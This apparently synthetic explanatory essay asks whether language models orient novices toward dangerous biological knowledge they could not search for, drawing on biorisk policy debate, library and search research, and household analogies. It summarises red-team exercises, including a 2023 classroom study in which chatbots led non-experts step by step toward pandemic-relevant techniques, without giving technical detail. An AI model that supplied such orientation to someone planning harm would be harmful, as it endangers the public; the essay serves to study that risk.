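# Knowing what to ask: whether language models guide novices to dangerous knowledge they could not have searched for

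## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to reply to people in ordinary language. Since 2023, biologists, AI companies and governments have argued over whether conversational models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini make it easier for untrained people to produce biological weapons. Both sides accept that much of the relevant science is public, in journals, textbooks and databases. One side concludes that a model that repeats it adds no risk, because anyone who wanted the information could look it up. The other side answers that people can only look something up if they already know what it is called, what kind of publication covers it, and have some idea that it matters. Trained biologists take this knowledge for granted, but beginners lack it. On this view, a model is dangerous because it can supply that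 knowledge to someone who describes a goal in everyday words.

The answer combines several claims about search engines, beginners, language models and what has kept biological weapons rare. Any one of them could be false while the others are true, but people tend to accept them all because the answer is plausible.

### A white crust on a cellar wall

Suppose a homeowner finds a white, powdery crust on the brickwork in her cellar. She doesn't know the word "efflorescence", the builders' name for the salt that water leaves behind when it seeps through masonry and evaporates at the surface. She wants to know what the crust is and how to remove it. These are known unknowns, things she knows she doesn't know and can therefore ask about. A search engine will probably help her with both questions, because the crust is common and many people have already described it online in words as vague as hers.

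She does not ask where the water is coming from, because nothing about the crust looks wet to her. Water may be moving through the wall from the soil outside, and the lasting repair may be a drain in the garden. In bad cases, the salt clogs the pores of the brick and the trapped water breaks off the brick's surface. For her these are unknown unknowns, meaning things she needs to know but does not know exist, so it does not occur to her to ask about them. (Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, made the phrase famous in 2002.) If she searches for a way to clean the wall, she will find one that removes the crust, but the crust will come back.

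She lacks orientation, which means knowing which subproblems, technical terms, methods and sources a goal involves. An oriented homeowner knows that the crust, the source of the water and the condition of the brick are separate matters, and she knows to look up "efflorescence" and "hydrostatic pressure" in guides to basement waterproofing. She may still not know whether the water comes from a leaking gutter or a high water table. Orientation is different from having the answers, but people arguing publicly about AI and biology often call both "information". Even a fact on a public web page is out of reach for someone who would never think to open that page.

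Suppose she now tells a model only that there is a white crust on her cellar wall and she wants it gone. If the reply includes the term "efflorescence", an explanation that moving water leaves it behind, and a question about how the ground slopes outside, she has learned what she should have been asking. A good web page for homeowners would have taught her the same thing, and pages that connect the layman's words to the builder's already exist for cellar walls. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often specialized fields lack that kind of help.

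In this debate, a novice is a person with little or no training or laboratory experience in the field in question. The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) included some with backgrounds in English, philosophy and political science, and a larger group from science and engineering who could program in Python. An engineer who has never studied biology may still know how to read a methods section and recognize when a result looks too good, skills that a philosophy graduate may have to learn. A claim about what novices cannot do should therefore indicate which novices it covers.

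Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. If the homeowner solves her problem with a model, but would have solved it as quickly with a search engine, the uplift is zero, however good the advice was. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, define the term more loosely, as the ability of AI to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, without specifying what the model is compared with. Most experimenters use the internet as the comparison. They give one group of participants models, while an internet-only control group may search the web but may not use models.

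It has become harder to keep language models out of that control group, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links. Zhang and colleagues had their controls search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Few people do this outside an experiment, so someone who "just googles it" in 2026 is quite likely reading a model's output, and ordinary search is no longer a baseline without models.

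### What the two sides hold

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) is an early, brief statement of the worry. It concerns "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve legitimate research and also cause harm. Sandbrink argued that language models, unlike search engines, can combine many sources, explain complex material in terms a non-expert can follow, and "proactively point out variables that the user did not know to inquire about". The last of these abilities is the one relevant to unknown unknowns. He left open whether the models of the time taught dual-use subjects any better than search engines did, and claimed only that current or future systems had the potential to. His example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, doesn't fit an argument about beginners well, because the cult's lead scientist held a doctorate in virology.

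Two years later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) raised a different problem with the web. The company, which makes Claude, described the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and noted that a website cannot help in real time when somebody gets stuck. A sufficiently advanced model might act as a guide to what is reliable. The homeowner who has learned the word "efflorescence", for example, may find a dozen pages with conflicting advice about whether to seal the inside of the wall, and have no grounds for choosing between them. A model could be good at naming the problem and poor at picking the right page, or the reverse, so evidence for Sandbrink's claim is not automatically evidence for Anthropic's. The company added that it regards an AI-assisted attack as a low-probability, high-impact event and that its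 staff disagree about the size of the risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the skeptics more bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He wrote that it "was never true that Google could give you all the necessary information", because certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how can't be found there. This contradicts the skeptics' premise, whereas Sandbrink's reply is compatible with it. Amodei also compared the help he has in mind to technical support, where someone patiently talks a non-technical person through a repair over many exchanges. That is closer to coaching than to orientation, and a model might do a lot of one and little of the other.

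The simplest statement of the orientation argument comes from Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he contrasted typing a question and getting the information synthesized with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". His claim that people would probably fail is a guess about how they search, and experiments can test it.

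David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model before release, said, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." He was quoted in The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. His account is some evidence that models can provide information that users didn't ask for. It is weaker evidence about novices, because Relman is an expert who could tell at once that the additional material was worth having, and he presumably wrote expert prompts.

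NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, stated the skeptics' position most bluntly when it said that language models "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet, either about biology or about how to carry out laboratory experiments. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from a Washington think tank, objected that treating chatbots as the "sole gatekeepers of information" exaggerates how hard the information is to get. AI companies have used the same defense when reporters showed them worrying transcripts. Google, for example, told the New York Times that its biologists had judged one set of chats to contain only public and harmless material.

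Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the most careful version of the case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They asked about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow, and concluded that getting information from the models of the day "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack beyond what the internet alone makes possible. They based this on trials from 2023 and early 2024, not on logic alone, and acknowledged that stronger models could overturn it. Their test was whether models widen access "beyond what is already easily available", and almost all of the dispute is about what "easily" means. A search that is easy for a graduate student with the right vocabulary may be close to impossible for someone without it, so the fact that a document is public doesn't show who can easily find it.

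The NSCEB paper says that models offer nothing new, but concedes that they may help amateurs quickly collect and synthesize biological information. A proponent of the orientation argument would say that this is exactly the help the argument is about, and that "new information" was the wrong thing to look for.

Critics also made this objection online. When researchers reported in 2023 that a model stripped of its safeguards had helped volunteers plan how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, critics replied that the sources were all easy to find on Google. One of them also pointed out a more serious problem. When the volunteers got stuck, the researchers, who already knew what to ask, put the missing questions to the model themselves to see whether it could answer. If a model provides its most useful material only to people who already know what to ask for, then novices face the same obstacle with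 a chatbot as with a search engine, and the argument from orientation fails.

### The five premises

Written out, the argument that models endanger the public by orienting novices has five premises:

1. Searching takes terms that the searcher must already have.
2. Novices lack those terms, and often do not know that they lack them.
3. A model can supply the terms, and the questions that go with them, from a goal stated in plain words.
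4. The novice can use what the model supplies.
5. Missing orientation is a main thing that stops novices who would otherwise build a biological weapon.

Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and the conclusion needs all of them to hold to a fair degree. If the argument fails, so does the claim that language models lead beginners to dangerous knowledge they could not have found on their own. Models might still add to the danger in other ways, for instance by speeding up the work of experts.

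If premise 1 is false and search engines handle vague, everyday descriptions well, a novice could type in the problem, learn the proper term from the first page of results, and search again with that term, as the homeowner does with her crust. The skeptics would then be right in the strong sense that the public literature is open to nearly everyone.

Premise 2 could also fail if novices lack the vocabulary but know that they lack it. A person who knows there is a whole field he has not learned can buy the introductory textbook, enroll in a course or ask somebody. A model would save him time without giving him anything he could not have got otherwise. Saving time still matters, since people give up on long projects, but it is a smaller worry than the original one.

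Premise 3 is about what models can supply, whether or not a company's safeguards would block the reply. (Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its own trials for this reason.) The premise fails if models answer only the question asked, or if the overview they volunteer is wrong or leaves out the part that matters. A homeowner who reads a chatbot's confident answer that she has mold will buy bleach and stop looking. The NSCEB paper listed this among the risks of language models, warning that they could make novices believe they have all the knowledge they need. If the novice is a would-be attacker, that false belief might benefit the public, since he would spend months on a flawed plan.

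Using an overview takes some of the skill that the overview was supposed to replace, which is a problem for premise 4. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them, and concluded that the participants were not drawing out the best help available. Researchers call the skill of drawing out that help elicitation. Although the Transformer article quotes Götting, it describes models as useful to "people who know what to ask for". If this premise fails, the danger would still come from people with some training, who are less numerous than novices but still a sizeable group.

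Only premise 5 concerns weapons, and someone could accept the other four and still think the argument irrelevant. Peppin and colleagues stress that access to information is usually an early stage in a chain that also includes materials, equipment, laboratory skill and release. A model might give a novice an excellent account of everything the project involves without making him any more able to do it. Much of the doubt centers on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down or usually goes unwritten. According to Chan and colleagues, studies in wet laboratories, where people handle cells, DNA and liquids by hand, find that tacit knowledge remains a substantial barrier, while AI helps mainly with work on a computer. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create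 a false sense of security, and that models can put into words what a technical project needs to succeed.

History is little help in deciding between them. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to say whether "knowledge [is] the actual barrier that's preventing people from using bioweapons" or something else is. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and a lack of orientation cannot explain why hardly any of these graduates have attacked anyone.

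Amodei answers that people seldom have both the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale, and that a model would give the ability to people who already have the wish. Premise 5 is about those people. Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that most of them may lack the patience for a process that takes months even with a model guiding them.

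## Why searching requires knowledge that novices lack

The idea that people need some knowledge before they can look for more goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, whose title character argues that nobody can inquire into anything. People have no need to inquire into what they already know, and they cannot inquire into what they don't know because they don't know what to look for. Petrie (1981), in *The Dilemma of Enquiry and Learning*, took this to be the fundamental question about education, since it seems to make learning impossible.

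People do learn, so Meno's argument must be flawed. Its main flaw is that it treats knowledge as all or nothing. The homeowner with the white crust on her cellar wall doesn't know what the crust is, but she knows where it is, what it looks like and that she wants it gone. That is enough to start a search and to recognize a photograph of the same thing. The argument still holds for the water moving through the wall, because she doesn't suspect it is there and so has nothing to describe.

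Plato's Socrates answers Meno by asking a slave boy who has never studied geometry to double the area of a square. The boy doubles the side, and under questioning sees that the new square is four times as large as the old one. Eventually he agrees that the answer is a square built on the old one's diagonal, and Socrates concludes that the boy must have known this since before his birth. A less mystical explanation is that Socrates knew which questions to ask. He also draws the diagonal himself and tells the boy what the experts call it.

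### At the reference desk

Before the web, librarians dealt with this problem every day. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) interviewed librarians in specialist libraries, who told him that visitors seldom begin by asking for what they want. One visitor asked for an address from a directory but needed a search on molds. Another wanted to check whether a place existed, and the librarian ended up looking for information on rat repellents.

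Taylor described four stages in forming a question. At first a person has only a vague dissatisfaction, which he probably can't put into words. Then he has a rambling mental description, and after that a clear statement of what he is unsure about. Finally he recasts the statement to suit what he thinks the library's files can deliver, which Taylor called the "compromised" need. Visitors tended to arrive at the desk with a compromised question, and a good librarian worked backwards from it, mostly by finding out why the visitor wanted to know. People who could not define what they wanted could often explain what it was for, but card catalogs and search boxes had no way to ask them.

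Taylor also separated commands from questions. A person who gives a command knows exactly which item he wants and how the library labels it. Information scientists now call this known-item search. They contrast it with exploratory search, in which the searcher doesn't know the field, is unsure how to reach the goal, or hasn't settled on a goal. The skeptics' remark that anyone could look the information up is true of known-item search. The critics who found the 2023 volunteers' sources easy to google were doing known-item searches, because they already had the list. Their searches don't show whether the volunteers could have compiled that list themselves, which would have required exploratory search.

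In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) applied Taylor's problem to computer search. Retrieval systems of the time used what they called "best match", treating the query as a description of the ideal document and returning the texts that most resembled it. Belkin and colleagues objected that a document sets out what its author knows, while a query comes from what the searcher doesn't know, so there is little reason to expect the two to look alike. They said the searcher has an "anomalous state of knowledge", meaning she recognizes that what she knows is inadequate for her problem but can't specify what she needs. They proposed that a system should collect a description of the problem instead of a query, and improve its response over several exchanges.

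They tried out part of this proposal by interviewing people about their problems and turning what they said into networks of associated words. Of 35 people, only two had a problem for which best match seemed appropriate. The researchers judged this from the shape of the networks and did not count failed searches. Still, such a small proportion supports premise 1, that searching takes terms the searcher must already have.

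The theory of anomalous states of knowledge gives less support to the part of premise 2 that says novices often don't know what they lack. People don't consult a retrieval system about gaps they haven't noticed, and an anomalous state of knowledge begins only when someone notices that something is missing. The theory therefore covers gaps that people know about but describe badly.

### Whether beginners ask

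Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, came closer to testing that part. They had noticed that beginners asked few questions at a computing seminar meant for them, and that experienced programmers took over the discussion. They suspected that people ask the most questions when the material is slightly beyond them, and fewer when it is far beyond them.

The participants were 60 psychology students who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple editor. Everyone then worked through a manual for a different editor, called NED, saying their thoughts and questions aloud while the experimenter stayed silent. Half the students in each group had an easy manual, which used everyday language and began with concrete examples. The other half had a hard manual, which was written for experienced readers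 and began with abstract concepts.

With the easy manual, the untrained students asked questions on an average of 15.1 concepts and the trained students on 5.9. With the hard manual, the untrained students asked on 12.5 and the trained students on 15.3. Miyake and Norman concluded that "knowing too little is just as disadvantageous as knowing too much" for asking questions. The untrained students turned back to earlier pages about twice as often in the hard manual as in the easy one, which suggests that they were still trying to follow it.

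The reversal is statistically solid, but most of it comes from the trained students having little to ask about the easy manual. With the hard manual, the untrained students asked only 2.8 fewer questions than the trained ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with 15 people in each group and this much variation between them. The gap became significant when Miyake and Norman adjusted for how many questions each student had asked in a warm-up task, learning an African board game, in which the untrained students with the hard manual happened to be the most talkative group. The experiment therefore shows that beginners ask somewhat less than they should, but it doesn't show that they are unable to ask.

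The students had a text that prompted questions such as "Is NED a person?" Someone facing an empty search box has no such prompts and might ask fewer questions. But the training that separated the two groups took less than an hour. If a short session with a simple manual is enough to get people asking useful questions, then the ignorance in premise 2 is real but easy to correct, at least when the subject is text editors.

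### Guessing the word

A person with a clear question still has to think of the words that the right source uses. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas. In every area, two people chose the same term for an object less than 20% of the time. So if a system's designer gives each item a single name, most users will not find the item on their first try.

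*Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing* (Bates, 1996) collects similar results from libraries. In a 1954 experiment, 340 library students suggested subject headings for six books, and each book received an average of 62 different headings. Most of the books were simple to classify, such as *The Complete Dog Book*. In a 1988 study, pairs of experienced searchers wrote searches for the same question. The two searches were identical in 1.5% of 800 comparisons, and in more than half they shared at most a quarter of their terms.

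These were mostly people with training, so mismatched words are not a problem only for novices. But an expert whose first term fails has others to try. If each guess had a 20% chance of matching the needed term and the guesses were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* guesses succeeded would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 49% for three guesses and 89% for ten.

This calculation overestimates the novice's chances, however, because his guesses are not independent. A person who has never encountered the word "efflorescence" will not produce it in ten attempts. Suppose half of the needed terms are everyday words, which a novice has a 40% chance of guessing on each attempt, and the other half are technical words he never guesses. His first guess still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but he now finds the term within ten guesses only about 50% of the time, and further guessing hardly helps.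 Projects also tend to need more than one term. If a goal has five subproblems, each with its own term, the novice has to find all five.

| Chance of finding every term needed | 1 guess per term | 3 guesses per term | 10 guesses per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One term, independent guesses at 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| One term, from a field where novices guess half the terms at 40% and never guess the rest | 20% | 39% | 50% |
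| Five terms, independent guesses at 20% | 0.03% | 3% | 57% |

The sums also hold only if the novice can recognize a correct guess. If the homeowner tries "mold" and believes the pages she finds, she will not guess again.

None of this applies to an unknown unknown, because the homeowner makes no guesses about the source of the water. With *n* = 0, the formula gives a zero chance of success, even if every guess would be certain to work. Better search technology can make each guess more likely to work, but she won't make any guesses unless something brings up the subject first.

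### Public knowledge that nobody has connected

Even experts can overlook public knowledge. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson introduced the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) explained in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that one set of articles may show that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If the two sets never cite each other, and no third article cites both, nobody may have noticed that A might affect C.

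Swanson's first example was fish oil and Raynaud's disease, a condition in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Together the articles implied that fish oil might help these patients, but no citations connected the two groups of articles. In 1988 doctors at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) later repeated Swanson's discovery with their own computer searches.

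This is good evidence against the assumption that whatever is public is also known, but it is weaker evidence about novices. A beginner who wants to repeat what others have done needs connections that experts have already made, and a textbook probably explains them. Swanson himself worked in a library school, so his example could even encourage a determined outsider. But Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that recognizing which connections mean something takes "a high level of subject expertise". Their software listed the words that two sets of article titles had in common, and a person still had to decide which words were worth following up.

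### Watching people search

If premises 1 and 2 are true, experts should search better than novices, and researchers have found that they usually do. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) analyzed long-term logs of web activity in medicine, finance, law and computer science. Experts wrote longer and more technical queries and were more successful. They were also more likely to return to an earlier page and take a different path from it. The researchers could not examine everyone in the logs, so they identified experts by the websites they visited. That makes the vocabulary result a little circular, since people who read specialist sites have just seen specialist words.

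Experts and novices differ less in vocabulary than one might expect from the orientation argument. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) summarizes research finding that experts are 50% more likely than novices to use words from a specialist lexicon. If novices used such words in 20 of every 100 queries, experts would use them in 30. The paper also describes a study in which psychology experts found more correct answers than novices, especially in complex searches, mainly because they kept rewording their queries with terms from the field.

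General training in a field doesn't make someone as effective at searching as a specialist. *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (2015) compared people highly proficient in particular programming languages with people who had general programming expertise, and found the specialists more effective. An engineer who takes up biology may be in a similar position to the general programmers, or a worse one.

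Skill at searching can make up for some of the missing knowledge. In *Efforts of search and subject expertise on information seeking* (1990), computer scientists and professional searchers looked things up in a database about hypertext. Both groups did better than novices, and the professional searchers were slightly faster than the computer scientists, even though hypertext was the computer scientists' subject. This counts against the strong form of premise 1, because the searchers did not need to be experts in the topic. However, someone without a scientific background is unlikely to be a professional searcher.

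Newer work adds only limited evidence. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of digital shopping advisors, reviews research in which novices browse without a fixed goal and judge products by brand and price, while experts look at what the product does. In *The Effects of Domain Expertise on a User's Conversational Search*, Sobha and Hauff had people search through a chatbot connected to Bing and found no significant difference between experts and novices in jargon, query length or speed. The study was a student project and didn't score whether anyone found a good answer, so it is weak evidence that chatbots let novices search as well as experts.

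All these studies measure how well novices pursue known unknowns, but they can't show how common unknown unknowns are, which is a major limitation for premise 2. In the experiments, the researchers usually assigned the search tasks, so they supplied the question. The logs contain only the queries that people typed, so they leave out questions that never occurred to those people.

### Learning the terms along the way

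Skeptics can reply that most of this treats a search as a single query, whereas people type something vague, read a little, pick up a better word and search again. Bates named this "berrypicking" in 1989 because the searcher gathers what she needs bit by bit, like someone picking berries from scattered bushes. She often changes her question as she goes. One of Taylor's students, looking for a definition of "Gaussian curvature", found nine books in the library catalog under "Curves". He was about to try "Surfaces" when he noticed a card headed "Curves on surfaces". Another student found that several unpromising books had the same shelf number, and went to see what else was on that shelf. Neither student had a plan for using the library or knew the right heading in advance, but both learned where to look from the catalog.

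Search engines have also become much better at handling queries that use the wrong words. Furnas and colleagues calculated that giving each item many names, weighted by how likely people are to use them, would make searches succeed three to five times as often. A search engine that indexes the full text of millions of pages does something like this automatically, because different writers describe the same thing in different words. Since about 2019, Google and Bing have also used neural networks to match queries to pages by meaning. The 20% in the table is for a system that accepts only one name for each thing, so it doesn't apply to a homeowner who types "white powder on basement wall" into a search engine today.

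In 1996, Bates proposed that catalogs pass the user's word through a "hub" that connects it to the indexer's term. She noted that the hub could be visible, so that people learn better terms from it, or hidden. Modern search engines mostly hide this step, but the effect on beginners is much the same because the page they find contains the proper term.

Other sources exist to orient newcomers. An encyclopedia article names the parts of a subject, and a review article summarizes past work and suggests reading for researchers from neighboring fields. A textbook's table of contents lists topics that a beginner didn't know to ask about. Authors also volunteer information, as when a good page about the crust mentions the water, so even a static page can make readers aware of something they didn't know they were missing.

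People can also ask other people, as all of Taylor's student searchers did at some point. One of his librarians described a man who wanted something on "contact terminals". The librarian, who had practical experience in radio engineering, went through several kinds of electrical terminal with him until they found the one he meant. Online forums offer the same kind of help to anyone with an internet connection, and the people who answer often point out that the question is the wrong one.

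Together, these points refute premise 1 as written. Searchers can begin without the right terms if their starting point is close enough that the first results contain better ones. For most everyday problems, the web provides such a starting point.

The case is weaker in specialized research fields, where fewer pages are written for outsiders or start from a layman's description than on a subject like cellar walls. Matching by meaning helps only if a suitable page exists and the novice's description means roughly the same thing as the specialist's term. The two often differ, because the novice has described a symptom or a goal and the literature is about a mechanism.

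Berrypicking also stops when the searcher is satisfied. The student looking for Gaussian curvature kept searching because he knew he hadn't found it. The homeowner who finds a method for cleaning brick has no reason to open another page unless the first one happens to mention the water.

Forums are less useful to a person planning to harm others, because he can't safely say why he wants the information. Taylor's librarians thought this reason was the most important thing to learn from a visitor. If he invents a harmless purpose, the advice he gets will suit that purpose, and the unrequested suggestions, which are the valuable part, may be irrelevant to what he needs.

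### What remains of the two premises

Only a weaker version of Premise 1 holds. Prior knowledge makes searching faster and more reliable, and the advantage probably grows as the subject gets more specialized. None of the studies above measured how many attempts a beginner needs to get from a plain description to the right part of the biological literature, so one can only guess at the size of the advantage there without looking at trials in which novices tried it.

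The first half of premise 2, that novices lack the terms, is well supported if it means that they know fewer of the terms than experts do. The argument for the second half, that novices often don't know what they lack, is convincing, but researchers have done very little to measure it. The most direct test, Miyake and Norman's experiment, found a modest effect among students learning to use a text editor.

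Novices who take on a biological project know that they don't know biology, and can start with a textbook. They can't see the smaller gaps in their knowledge, such as a step that everyone in the field takes for granted or a problem covered in a neighboring field's textbooks. They might discover these gaps if they read for long enough, but they would have to read a lot that is irrelevant to their goal, and they couldn't tell when they had read enough.

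## How a language model can supply questions a novice would not ask

Premise 3 is that a model can supply the terms and questions a beginner lacks when he states his goal in plain words. To do this, a model may have to find the technical term for a lay description, split a goal into subproblems, ask the user for missing details, name sources worth reading, and raise considerations the user didn't ask about. Researchers have mostly studied these tasks separately, and models do some of them much better than others.

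### A box of home movies

Suppose a man finds his late father's home movies in the attic. The reels smell sour and the film has gone wavy. He wants to show them to his family at Christmas and wonders whether the old projector still works.

An archivist would recognize "vinegar syndrome", the slow breakdown of the acetate plastic in old film. The plastic gives off acetic acid as it decays, and the acid speeds up the decay. The film also shrinks, so a projector can tear it. The fumes can start the same process in healthy reels stored in the same box. The table lists what the man could give a model, what a good reply would contain, and the nearest thing he could do with a search engine.

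| Operation | What he gives the model | What a good reply contains | The equivalent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the term | "The film smells sour and has gone wavy" | "Vinegar syndrome" | "old film smells sour" |
| Splitting the goal | "I want to show these at Christmas" | Check the film's condition, slow the decay, have the film scanned, show the copy | "how to watch old home movies", then a search for each part he learns about |
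| Asking for details | The same incomplete request | "Does the film lie flat? How wide is it?" | None, since the engine returns results for whatever he typed |
| Naming sources | "Where can I read about this?" | A storage guide from the Image Permanence Institute, a preservation laboratory in Rochester, New York | "acetate film storage guide", once he has the word "acetate" |
| Raising unasked points | Nothing | Keep the sour reels away from the others, and don't put them through the projector | None, unless a page he opens for another reason mentions it |

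### From a description to its name

For this man, a search engine would probably find the term as quickly as a model would, because many people have complained online about film that smells of vinegar. A model has more of an advantage when the description is long and rambling. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports that requests for half-remembered books in one collection averaged 156 words. Queries in standard search tests average 7 to 20 words, and older keyword systems struggle with requests as long and uncertain as the ones about books.

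Models also fail to find the right word for a description more often than their fluency suggests. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models the definitions of 1,503 English words, with 21 tries per word. Each model failed all 21 tries on 15% to 29% of the words. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but the word was "unilateralism", which it picked correctly from a list of four. When told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

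Across all the English failures, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over trying again. A novice can't give that hint because he doesn't know the word. Asking the model whether it is sure wouldn't help him either, since the models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

These were downloadable models from 2024, far weaker than the ones most people use now, and within each model family the larger ones failed less often. A closely related term may also be good enough. Somebody who looks up "isolationism" will soon come across "unilateralism", just as Taylor's student got from "Curves" to "Curves on surfaces". The more serious error is a plausible term for a different problem, such as "mildew" for these films.

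### From a goal to its parts

People who are new to a subject seem to want an outline first. In *HiPaper* (2026), a study of a system for sorting through academic papers, one participant said that in an unfamiliar field they first needed to learn "what kinds of content exist at the level of broad modules". In a familiar field, the same person could start with keywords. Participants rated the system's search and discovery features significantly higher when the topic was new to them.

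But people don't always realize they need an outline. *Tasks, Time, and Tools* (2024), a survey of how people research things online, found that respondents didn't think they needed tools for making sense of a subject. One explanation it offers is that people underestimate how complicated an unfamiliar subject is until they are deep in it. The man with the films thinks his only problem is a projector that may not work. If he tells a model about Christmas and the smell, the reply can split his goal into parts he hadn't considered. If he asks only how to replace a projector bulb, he will probably get only instructions for that. Taylor's librarians avoided this by finding out why a visitor wanted to know, but a model has the reason only if the user gives it or the model asks.

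Some parts of a problem are also hard to name until another part has been solved. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a "need graph", which lists every piece of information a task requires and draws an arrow from one piece to another when the second can be named only after the first is found. Pieces at depth zero can be named from the request alone. For the films, "What is that smell?" is at depth zero. "How far has the film shrunk?" is at depth one, because he has to learn about the decay before the question makes sense. "Which firms can scan shrunken film?" is at depth two. An archivist has been through the process before and could name all three at once. A model trained on what archivists have written may be able to as well.

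Levy and colleagues trained a small model to ask search questions that lead to more of the required information. They tested it on trivia questions that take several lookups in sequence. On the set with the longest sequences, it found 89.5% of the required evidence, while the same model without the training found 78.3% after the same number of questions. Its score fell by more than eight points when the researchers hid the results of its earlier questions, so its later questions depended on those results.

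The training was better at teaching the model what to ask than when to stop, and the additional evidence did not clearly improve its final answers.

### The MIT classroom exercise

In a well-known class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, each chatbot answer supplied the term for the next question. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how people without a scientific background spent an hour investigating whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They worked in three groups of three or four, and each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots. People with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part.

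The groups began with broad questions about what might cause a future pandemic. Later they asked how scientists normally carry out one part of the work, and the replies named a laboratory technique. The groups didn't need to know beforehand that the technique existed, and once they had its name they could ask for published protocols. The protocols listed equipment, so they asked about equipment next.

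The chatbots also left out a requirement that makes one of the options they discussed considerably harder. Soice and colleagues noticed the omission because they knew the field, but a group relying on the chatbots alone would have had no reason to ask about the requirement.

Soice and colleagues call their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledge that they kept no detailed records. They relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk, which may have given them some of their questions. Sandbrink pointed out that no comparison group tried to find the same information on the internet alone. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from a chatbot.

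Each step in the sequence also resembles Bates's berrypicking, and a patient reader might have followed the same path through web pages. The exercise is decent evidence that a chatbot can lead beginners from one term to the next within an hour, but it does not show how much longer they would have needed without one.

### Questions back to the user

A clarifying question can teach a beginner something even if he can't answer it. The man who is asked "Does the film lie flat?" learns that flatness matters, and he will probably go and look. Taylor's librarians oriented their visitors partly by asking such questions, so premise 3 has a real weakness if models seldom ask them.

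Older models hardly ever asked users to clarify ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models were the most likely to ask for clarification, but did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less.

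Su and Cardie suggest that models answer directly because training rewards replies that people rate as helpful, and a direct answer looks helpful. The newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. The questions were trivia, where a wrong guess does little harm. A reply that listed every actress who fit the question would presumably also have counted as a direct answer, although it would have shown the user that the question had several meanings.

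Later models ask more often when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, but they vary widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

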